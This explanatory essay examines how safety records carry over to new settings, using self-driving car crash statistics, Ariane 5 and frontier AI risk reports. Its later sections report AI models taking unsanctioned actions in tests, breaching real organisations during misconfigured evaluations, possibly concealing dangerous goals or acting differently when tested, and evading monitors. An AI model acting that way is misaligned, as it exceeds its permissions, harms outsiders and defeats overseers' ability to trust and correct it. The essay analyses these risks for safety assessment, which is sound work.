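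The record itself can also change or contain errors. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories. In 2017, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had used Tesla's data to report that airbag crashes in Teslas fell by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, a component of Autopilot. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* describes a replication by researchers who obtained data through a lawsuit and concluded that the claim was not well founded because of problems with the mileage figures. An error in the mileage changes a crash rate just as much as an error in the number of crashes, but it is easier to overlook because nobody investigates miles driven without a crash.

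### Two companies in one city

Even a fairly narrow reference class, such as driverless cars in San Francisco, can include systems with different safety records. Waymo and Cruise both ran driverless cars there under the same regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares their crash rates with those of human ride-hail drivers, using about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo's rate was lower than the human benchmark, and Cruise's was significantly higher. A combined rate would have been accurate for neither company and would have depended mostly on how far each had driven.

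A researcher can also narrow the reference class by accident. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and its form has a field for the type of driver or operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "None" for driverless cars, whereas Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting the crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "None" gives 455 from Waymo and one from another company, so someone could publish the result as a study of driverless cars in general without realising that it was almost entirely about Waymo.

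### How Waymo chooses its human benchmark

Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons of its cars with human drivers. Jang recounts that they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over the first 7.1 million miles, and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo now updates the results on a public website, using the crashes it must report to NHTSA. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

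The comparison uses police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and excludes freeways. Crash rates differ within a county, so Waymo weights each area by the miles its own cars drive there. This is the same kind of correction as Goodall's, but Waymo applies it to the human drivers. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the correction doesn't account for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

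These are the rates of crashes in which anyone reported an injury, per million miles:

| City | Waymo's distance (million miles) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
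| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo adjusts the human rates upwards because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for only a small part of the difference.

A better objection is that driverless cars are often empty. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 14% of those with an empty car caused an injury, compared with 44% with an occupied driverless car and 66% with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash led to injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. This is a good answer because an empty car should reduce injuries but not airbag deployments.

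Jang also cites a 2026 study led by Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, which found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. The study counts a different type of crash, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 82%, but it also shows fewer crashes for Waymo.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Goodall (2021) notes in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. A city that wants to know whether driverless cars would reduce crashes should compare them with all human drivers. A sober, attentive passenger deciding whether to drive or take a driverless taxi needs a stricter benchmark. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a benchmark for unimpaired drivers.

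### Moving to Austin and Atlanta

Austin and Atlanta have the shortest records in the table, so we can test how well the three longer records predict theirs. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles together had about 165 injury crashes in 241.6 million miles, or 0.68 per million. At that rate, Waymo should have had about 14 injury crashes in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. The published rates correspond to 11 and 7. Both differences are well within chance variation, so the record carried over.

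We could instead carry over the percentage reduction. Waymo's rate in the three older cities was 82% below the human benchmark, which would predict about 13 injury crashes in Austin and 10 in Atlanta. These forecasts are also compatible with the results. The two methods give quite different forecasts for Atlanta because its human benchmark is so high, but seven crashes are too few to show which method is better. Anyone forecasting crashes in a city with unusually safe or dangerous roads still has to decide whether those roads affect Waymo as much as they affect human drivers.

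This test is easier than a real forecast. Waymo drove many of the miles in the older cities after it had started in Austin and Atlanta, so the cars in all five cities ran similar software. A forecast made before Waymo expanded to those two cities would have relied on the record of older versions.

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than past crash rates, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and treats crash data as a check afterwards. It argues that good results increase confidence that the same process will work in new areas. Zhao and colleagues modelled a similar argument, in which each system comes from a common development process. Because the argument relies on a shared process, another company couldn't use Waymo's record to support its own safety claim merely by choosing the same cities.

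The result for Atlanta is also less certain for rarer harms. Waymo says in a blog post that its safety performance remained robust as its operating environment changed, and cites Atlanta's different road layouts and traffic. The data support this for injury crashes. Waymo's cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the upper 95% bound on the rate is still about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. The claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers in Atlanta therefore still depends partly on data from the other cities.

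### Predicting one city from three others

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) tests several ways to predict Waymo's crashes in a city from its record elsewhere. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Insurers face the same problem as the pharmacy's developer because they have to set a price for a new city before they have data on Waymo's crashes there.

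He used 648 reported crashes of any severity from June 2025 to April 2026 in four cities. He left out one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three, and scored it by the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual number of crashes in the omitted city. Scores closer to zero are better. A single rate for all cities scored −133 in total, while hierarchical models scored between −28 and −30.

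Some of this large difference comes from the mileage estimates. Jang didn't have the distance driven in each city during the period, so he divided the total according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven there. This gives too few miles to cities where Waymo was growing fastest. We can get better estimates by subtracting the city totals for June 2025, which EVMagz reports, from those that Waymo published for March 2026:

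| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Miles from city totals (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

The last column is slightly too high because the new miles cover only nine of the eleven months. Using the new miles reduces the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from 3.5 in Jang's figures to 1.7, and Austin no longer looks unusually dangerous.

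The cities still differ. With the new miles, the combined rate in the other three cities predicts 206 crashes in Phoenix, but Phoenix had 134. That gap is too large to be due to chance. A developer that treated the cities as interchangeable would have overestimated Phoenix's crashes by about half, even with the same company and much the same software.

Jang then asked whether it helps to borrow most from the cities that are most alike. He trained a small neural network to measure similarity, using data about roads, population, land use and crashes by human drivers. Models that used this measure, or simpler measures, did no better than one that treated the cities as exchangeable. This is unsurprising for Austin, because its similarity to Phoenix was 0.91, where 1 means identical, yet the two cities had the highest and lowest crash rates in his data.

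The test was too small to show that similarity is useless. Jang simulated data in which his measure was correct by design and found he would need about twelve cities for an 80% chance of seeing it beat a simpler measure. More miles in the same four cities would help little, because they provide only four examples of how a city's features relate to its crashes.

His forecasts for new cities need caution too:

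| City | Median forecast (crashes per million miles) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

All three medians are far below the lowest rate in any existing city. The forecasts apparently leave out the effect of the software version that had most of the crashes. In the model, that version multiplies the rate by about six, so including it would give medians of roughly 4 to 7, close to the observed rates.

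Denver has the narrowest range because its roads resemble those of Phoenix and Austin. But Denver gets a lot of snow, and Waymo says none of its current cities gets an appreciable amount. Jang's model includes rain and fog but not snow. A narrow range can therefore leave out an obvious difference between cities.

### Taking the record onto freeways

Freeways are a new road type for Waymo's published record. Waymo says it has driven only limited miles on freeways and will report those miles separately once it has enough for a statistical comparison. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore applies to surface streets.

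The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 96%. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. Freeways have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. If we leave out crashes between vehicles at intersections and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, 136 remain in Waymo's table, compared with 427 expected, and the overall reduction falls from 82% to 68%.

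This estimate still assumes that Waymo's performance on each type of crash would be the same at freeway speeds, which is doubtful for rear-end crashes. In Jang's analysis of crash types, driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas human drivers hit and get hit equally often. A cautious stop that might only dent a bumper on a city street could kill someone on a freeway. Only data from freeways, or a convincing simulation of them, can show how often this would happen.

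### Noticing the difference beforehand

In the cases where the record misled people, the important difference was already known. Ariane 5's planners knew its flight path, Tesla recommended Autopilot mainly for freeways, and anyone could see that Waymo and Cruise were different companies. A reviewer needed to realise that the known difference affected the risk.

It is much easier to identify which difference matters after an accident. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in many ways, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviewers on such a project successfully handle thousands of potential problems. The flight path stands out now because we know it made one number in the software too large. A critic who had warned only that Ariane 5 was "different" would have been right but wouldn't have told the engineers what to test.

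The board recommended that engineers identify the assumptions built into software about the values it will receive, and check them against the conditions of use. It also recommended that suppliers declare the limits within which their equipment works. If the supplier had declared the limit on horizontal velocity, someone could have compared it with Ariane 5's planned flight path.

The pharmacy's developer could do the same by recording the range of conditions in the earlier deployments, such as the length of records, the number of changes per hour and the time before someone acts on a change, and comparing each range with the pharmacy's. If staff elsewhere had at least a day to notice a wrong entry, but a pharmacist may dispense a drug within the hour, the developer would know which test to run first. This comparison is harder for an AI agent than for a rocket, because an agent's limits don't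 appear as a single number in the code, and it would miss any difference that nobody thought to measure.

### Which moves people write about

These cases don't show how often records carry over successfully, because published cases aren't a random sample. An inquiry board wrote about Ariane 5 because it exploded. If the old software had worked, few people outside the project would have known that engineers had reused it.

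Suppose that companies move 1,000 systems to new settings and 50 of the moves fail. If researchers report 80% of the failures and 2% of the successes, readers will see 40 failures and 19 successes. They might conclude that two thirds of such moves fail, when the true figure is 5%.

Other records have the opposite bias. Tesla and Waymo both chose to publish crash rates that made their vehicles look safe, and a company with worse results has less reason to publish. NHTSA's mandatory reports avoid part of this bias because they cover every operator, but they don't include the distance driven. Researchers need that distance to calculate a crash rate, and Jang points out that only a few operators of driverless cars make it available.

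Companies also choose which new settings to enter. Waymo can delay a launch until it thinks its cars are ready, and start with cities that have no snow. Its success in Austin and Atlanta is evidence about places it chose and prepared for, and weaker evidence about a city someone else picks at random. To find out how often moves to new settings succeed, a regulator would have to list them before anyone knew the results, including those that companies considered and abandoned.

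## Frontier models, whose behaviour and settings both change

Ariane 5 flew old software on a new path, and Waymo took much the same software to new cities, so in both cases the setting changed more than the system did. With frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, both often change at once. Developers replace a model within months, and customers give the new one tasks and permissions that the old one never had. The pharmacy's developer faces both changes if the 40 organisations ran an older model and the pharmacy will run its successor.

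### Similar to a system that is already safe

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the arguments in safety cases for AI. Two of their types compare one system with another. In the first, the developer measures both systems and shows that the new one is no worse, for example that it misclassifies no more cases than people do. In the second, the developer argues that "System X is similar to System Y, which is safe", so X is safe too. Lee and colleagues treat this as reasoning by analogy and require the developer to show that the contexts match and that differences in scope or data don't bias the comparison.

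One of their examples is a diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. But an interface affects how doctors use a tool. If the old interface showed the tool's suggestion after the doctor had examined the scan and the new one shows it before, doctors may overlook errors they used to catch. The developer needs evidence that the new interface has no such effect, which two years of safe use with the old interface can't provide.

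In another example, a developer argues that its latest language model will run safely because two earlier versions have done so for over a year and the latest does at least as well on safety benchmarks. The argument depends on benchmark scores predicting incidents in use. The two earlier versions are weak evidence that they do, because both scored well and the developer has never seen what happens when a version scores badly.

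Lee and colleagues also found that comparative claims often name a baseline without stating whether anyone has shown it to be safe, or how much worse than the baseline would be too much. Omitting that limit matters most when each version is compared only with the one before. If the tests can't detect a 10% rise in the failure rate, ten successive versions could each fail 10% more often than the last and still pass as "no worse", raising the rate to 2.6 times its original value.

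### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses an argument of this kind in its risk reports. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company uses heavily itself and has released to a small number of customers. The report asks whether the model might misuse its access within an organisation in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. Part of the answer is what Anthropic calls a continuity argument:

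1. Earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, weren't able to hide dangerous goals reliably across a large volume of use.
2. If any of them had consistently pursued such goals, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs after release.
3. It saw none.
4. Its development process therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least "for models with traits broadly similar to these past models".

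The reference class here consists of models, not deployments. As in the hierarchical model of Zhao and colleagues, a shared process connects the old cases to the new one. Anthropic openly uses the argument to support a prior estimate of the risk, though it doesn't state that estimate as a number, and then adds evidence from training, tests and monitoring. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also lists experience with earlier models under "Prior expectations".

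The second step is essential. Suppose an assessor gives each model a 10% chance of having dangerous goals. A year of use with no sign of such goals lowers that estimate to 1.1% if a model that had them would reveal them in that time with 90% probability, but only to 9.1% if it would reveal them with 10% probability. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model that is better at concealment. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide to do nothing suspicious for many months because it can't risk being caught, but considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6.

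The sample is also small. If five earlier models were independent draws from one process and all proved free of dangerous goals, the upper 95% bound on the share of dangerous models from that process would still be 45%. Millions of conversations with each model would make the assessor more certain about those five, but the sample would still be only five models, so Anthropic needs its other evidence too.

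Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It expressed a similar reservation about an experiment in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models. Small changes to normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment, but the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

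In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) set conditions in advance for applying its assessment of Claude Opus 4 to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic also left out most evidence from Opus 4's use after release, to make the analysis easy to apply to later models. This is a good way to use a reference class, because the developer defines the class beforehand and some models fall outside it. But the developer still sets the conditions, so an outside reviewer should ask why those conditions matter.

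By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the gain in capability from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On capability alone, the record of recent models should therefore have counted for more as evidence about Model 2. But that record had worsened. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

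Anthropic was right to revise its estimate in response to the record. But "very low" and "low" are not safety claims in the sense used here, because they don't give a rate that later events could contradict.

### Forty settings and one model

Models and settings are what statisticians call crossed, meaning that each model can run in many settings and each setting can have many models. If the pharmacy developer's 40 deployments all ran the same model, they are a sample of 40 settings but only one model.

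Suppose models differ from one another as much as organisations did in the earlier example of minor errors, where the typical rate was 1% and about two thirds of organisations had between half and double that. If a new model isn't consistently better or worse than the old one, and if these two kinds of variation simply combine, the developer gets these predictions:

| What the developer predicts | Record | 95% range for the error rate |
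|---|---|---|
| Old model in a new organisation | 40 organisations | 0.25% to 4.0% |
| New model in an old organisation | That organisation's own rate of 1% | 0.15% to 6.8% |
| New model in a new organisation | 40 organisations | 0.09% to 10.6% |
| New model in a new organisation | 4,000 organisations | 0.10% to 10.5% |
| New model in a new organisation | 10 models in each of 40 organisations | 0.14% to 7.2% |

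Data from 4,000 organisations instead of 40 hardly helps to predict a new model's error rate, whereas data on nine more models would narrow the predicted range noticeably. These figures overstate how precisely the developer can predict the rate, because they treat the variation between models as known, and the developer can't estimate that variation with data on only one model.

Successive models from one company may be more alike than this, since they often share training methods and data. A developer with records of its last few models' error rates in the same organisations could check whether this is true. Without such records, it can run the new model on stored requests from all 40 organisations. This fills a second row of the grid without risk to customers, but it doesn't show how staff would have reacted to the new model's answers or what they would have asked next.

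Because the deployments share a model, they can also fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone discovers a way to make the model corrupt records, and that the method works in every organisation. The expected number of incidents across the 40 organisations is then two a year, but 95% of years have none and the rest have 40. A year without incidents at all 40 therefore provides no more evidence about this danger than a year without incidents at one.

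### When a new version can inherit a record

Under IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, a record of past use counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest this may be too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability by much. They ask how far an old version's record can support a claim about a new version when the assessor is fairly confident that the new version is no worse. The same mathematics applies when a single system moves to a new environment.

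Their method assumes the worst prior, as for the self-driving vehicles in two cities. Take the same figures for wrong dose changes as before: the developer is 90% confident that each version meets a target of one in 100,000, and wants to claim at most one in 1,000 for the new version. On its own, the new version would need about 755 error-free dose changes. With the old version's record as well, the formulas of Salako and colleagues give these numbers:

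| Error-free dose changes by the old version | Needed if 80% confident that the new version is no worse | Needed if 95% confident | Needed if 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 | 880 | 510 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 920 | 170 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,880 | 1,120 | 0 |

If the developer is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old record doesn't help. In this method, the record helps only if that confidence is higher than the developer's confidence that each version meets its own target of one in 100,000. Below that level, the exact figure makes no difference, so 85% would give the same results as 80%.

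At 95% confidence, a moderately long record helps a lot but a very long one does harm, for the same reason as with the two cities. The worst prior pairs an almost perfect old version with a new one that just misses the required rate. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this belief, since experience rarely supports it. They advise looking for knowledge that the assessor has failed to state. For example, the developer might be able to argue that the new version's chance of being an improvement doesn't depend on how good the old one was. They call it unethical and dangerous for the developer to choose an assumption simply because it gives the best result.

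"No worse than before" can rest on several kinds of evidence:

- **An added safeguard.** If the new version is the old one plus an independent safety monitor, it should fail only on demands where the old one also failed. This usually justifies very high confidence.
- **Repaired faults.** Engineers may have removed known defects, but repairs sometimes introduce new ones. The developer's confidence should depend on how often similar repairs have made a system worse.
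- **A better process.** Improved methods usually produce better systems, but this new version could be an unusually bad result or the old one an unusually good one.
- **A harsher test.** If the old setting had more of the demands that cause failures, the system should do at least as well in the new one.

A program that rejects doses above a fixed maximum belongs to the first kind if the developer adds it to an unchanged model. A newly trained model does not, because it may fail on requests that the old model handled, so the developer has to rely on the weaker argument from a better process.

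An overall improvement can also hide a decline at the pharmacy. Suppose the developer tests both models on 900 lookups and 100 edits. The old model makes nine errors on lookups and one on edits, while the new model makes three and five, so the total falls from ten to eight. But if half of the pharmacy's requests are edits, the error rate there rises from 1% to about 2.7%. The claim that the new model is "no worse" has to hold for the new mix of requests, and preferably for each kind of request that could cause serious harm.

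The comparison also has to cover overall risk, which can rise even when alignment improves. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but still rated its overall risk higher than that of earlier models, noting that it was more capable and worked more autonomously. If a new model is half as likely to take a harmful action on each task but does ten times as many tasks without review, harmful actions become five times as frequent.

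### New abilities, new users and rare harms

A clean record can come from a model's good behaviour or from its inability to do damage. If an older model never broke into a database it had no permission to read, perhaps it wouldn't have done so under any circumstances, or perhaps it didn't know how. The record looks the same in both cases, but it supports a claim that a successor with better hacking skills is safe only in the first. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's skills in software and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions, and that it was sometimes willing to take improper actions to finish a difficult task.

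New permissions have a similar effect. If the old agent could only edit records and the new one can also order drugs, orders are an untested kind of demand, and the frequentist bound must include their whole share of use. A developer can avoid this by keeping the permission off until it has tested the agent on orders.

Users change too, even when the model doesn't. People who want to misuse a model learn from failed attempts and share the methods that work, so one year's failed attacks aren't a random sample of the next year's attacks. The operational profile also depends partly on the safety record, since a good record encourages staff to check less and an unbroken safeguard attracts people who want to break it.

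Some harms are too rare for a deployment record to show that their probability is low enough. A developer would need almost 3,000 independent periods of use without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence and by counting alone, that a model meets Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% limit on the probability of one. It will have replaced the model long before then. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results only describe its behaviour in a setting where no customer will use it.

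### Tests that ran in the wrong setting

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 4% to 15%. The model had internet access, and the developer's classifiers, which detect and block dangerous use, were off.

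This frequency applies to runs with those tasks, that access and no classifiers. The most similar real deployments are those where a developer or a trusted customer lets an agent work online without the usual filters. The rate could be much lower for an ordinary customer. If classifiers stopped 95% of such actions, it would be about 0.4%, but someone would have to measure that 95% on actions of the same kind. The model might also exceed its instructions less often on the customer's tasks than on the testers' tasks.

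The risk to a whole deployment could also be much higher than 8.2%. An organisation with the same tasks and access, and no classifiers, would have about a 57% chance of at least one unsanctioned action in ten independent runs. To estimate the risk for its pharmacy from the "10 of 122" result, a hospital would therefore need to know how the pharmacy's tasks, safeguards and number of runs compare. The result is still useful because it shows that the model will take unsanctioned actions in at least one realistic configuration, and so which safeguards the safety case depends on.

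Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluators had wrongly assumed a setting in which the models could not harm outsiders. This error is more basic than choosing a poor reference class, because the evaluations didn't belong to the class the developer had put them in.

Unknown features of a setting can also undermine arguments that don't use frequencies. Lee and colleagues give the example that a system without access to external networks can't leak sensitive data. The reasoning is valid, but its premise is false if the system has access that nobody knows about. A safety case that relies on isolation therefore needs evidence of it, such as a failed attempt, shortly before each evaluation, to reach an outside computer from inside the test environment.

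Incidents like these also limit the use of the inheritance method, because Salako and colleagues consider only records without failures. They point out that after a failure, engineers usually fix a critical system and assess it again from scratch. They warn that the new assessment may be too optimistic if it ignores what the failure revealed about the original assumptions. A developer that repairs a misconfigured test should therefore ask how many of its earlier tests had the same fault, and what other assumptions nobody checked.

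### Harms without a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have no usable reference class. The lack of a suitable class is "a matter of degree, not kind", they write, because ordinary events have no uniquely correct class either. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for insurance. The probability of a political event is harder to estimate. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

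Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further along this scale. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

They accept that theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. No comparable law connects minor AI incidents to catastrophes, so a count of unsanctioned actions can't be used to estimate how often catastrophes will occur.

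Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have only personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while people with a strong forecasting record gave 0.38%. Past accuracy can't settle which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. If accuracy were measured by squared error, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably that the first was better.

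Forecasters can reply that people who refuse to give a number still use words such as "negligible" or "low", which readers interpret very differently. They can also reply that a number can be useful without a reference class if it comes with statements about what would change it. Suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI agent will break into a hospital's systems next year without being told to, and another thinks the chance is 2%. They may disagree about extinction for decades, but by the end of that year they will have evidence about whose view of AI agents is more accurate. Finally, forecasters can point out that the lack of a good estimate is no reason to treat a risk as small.

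Someone could also use many reference classes at once. Freitas Groff (2023) did this before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, and got prior probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the choice of class determines the answer. But using many classes can still help when the decision would be the same across the whole range. If a government would pay for a precaution even at a risk of 1 in 10,000, it doesn't need to choose between the classes.

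Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of such forecasts in public policy. They accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain the number behind its decision. A safety case meets this demand better than a bare forecast, because its purpose is to set out reasons. Similarly, Lee and colleagues recommend safety cases for harms that nobody has yet observed, because the developer has to state its claims, evidence and baselines openly.

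A safety case can also divide an unprecedented harm into steps, some of which have a track record. Anthropic separately assesses whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Suppose staff plant 100 simulated attempts and the monitors miss five. The upper 95% bound on the miss rate is about 10%, so a developer could claim that the monitors would miss at most one attempt in ten, without knowing how often the model would attempt harm.

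But this uses the 100 planted attempts as a reference class for the model's own attempts. People devised the planted ones, and a more capable successor may find methods they didn't think of. The developer would need to repeat the exercise with each new model, and ideally let the new model devise some of the attempts.
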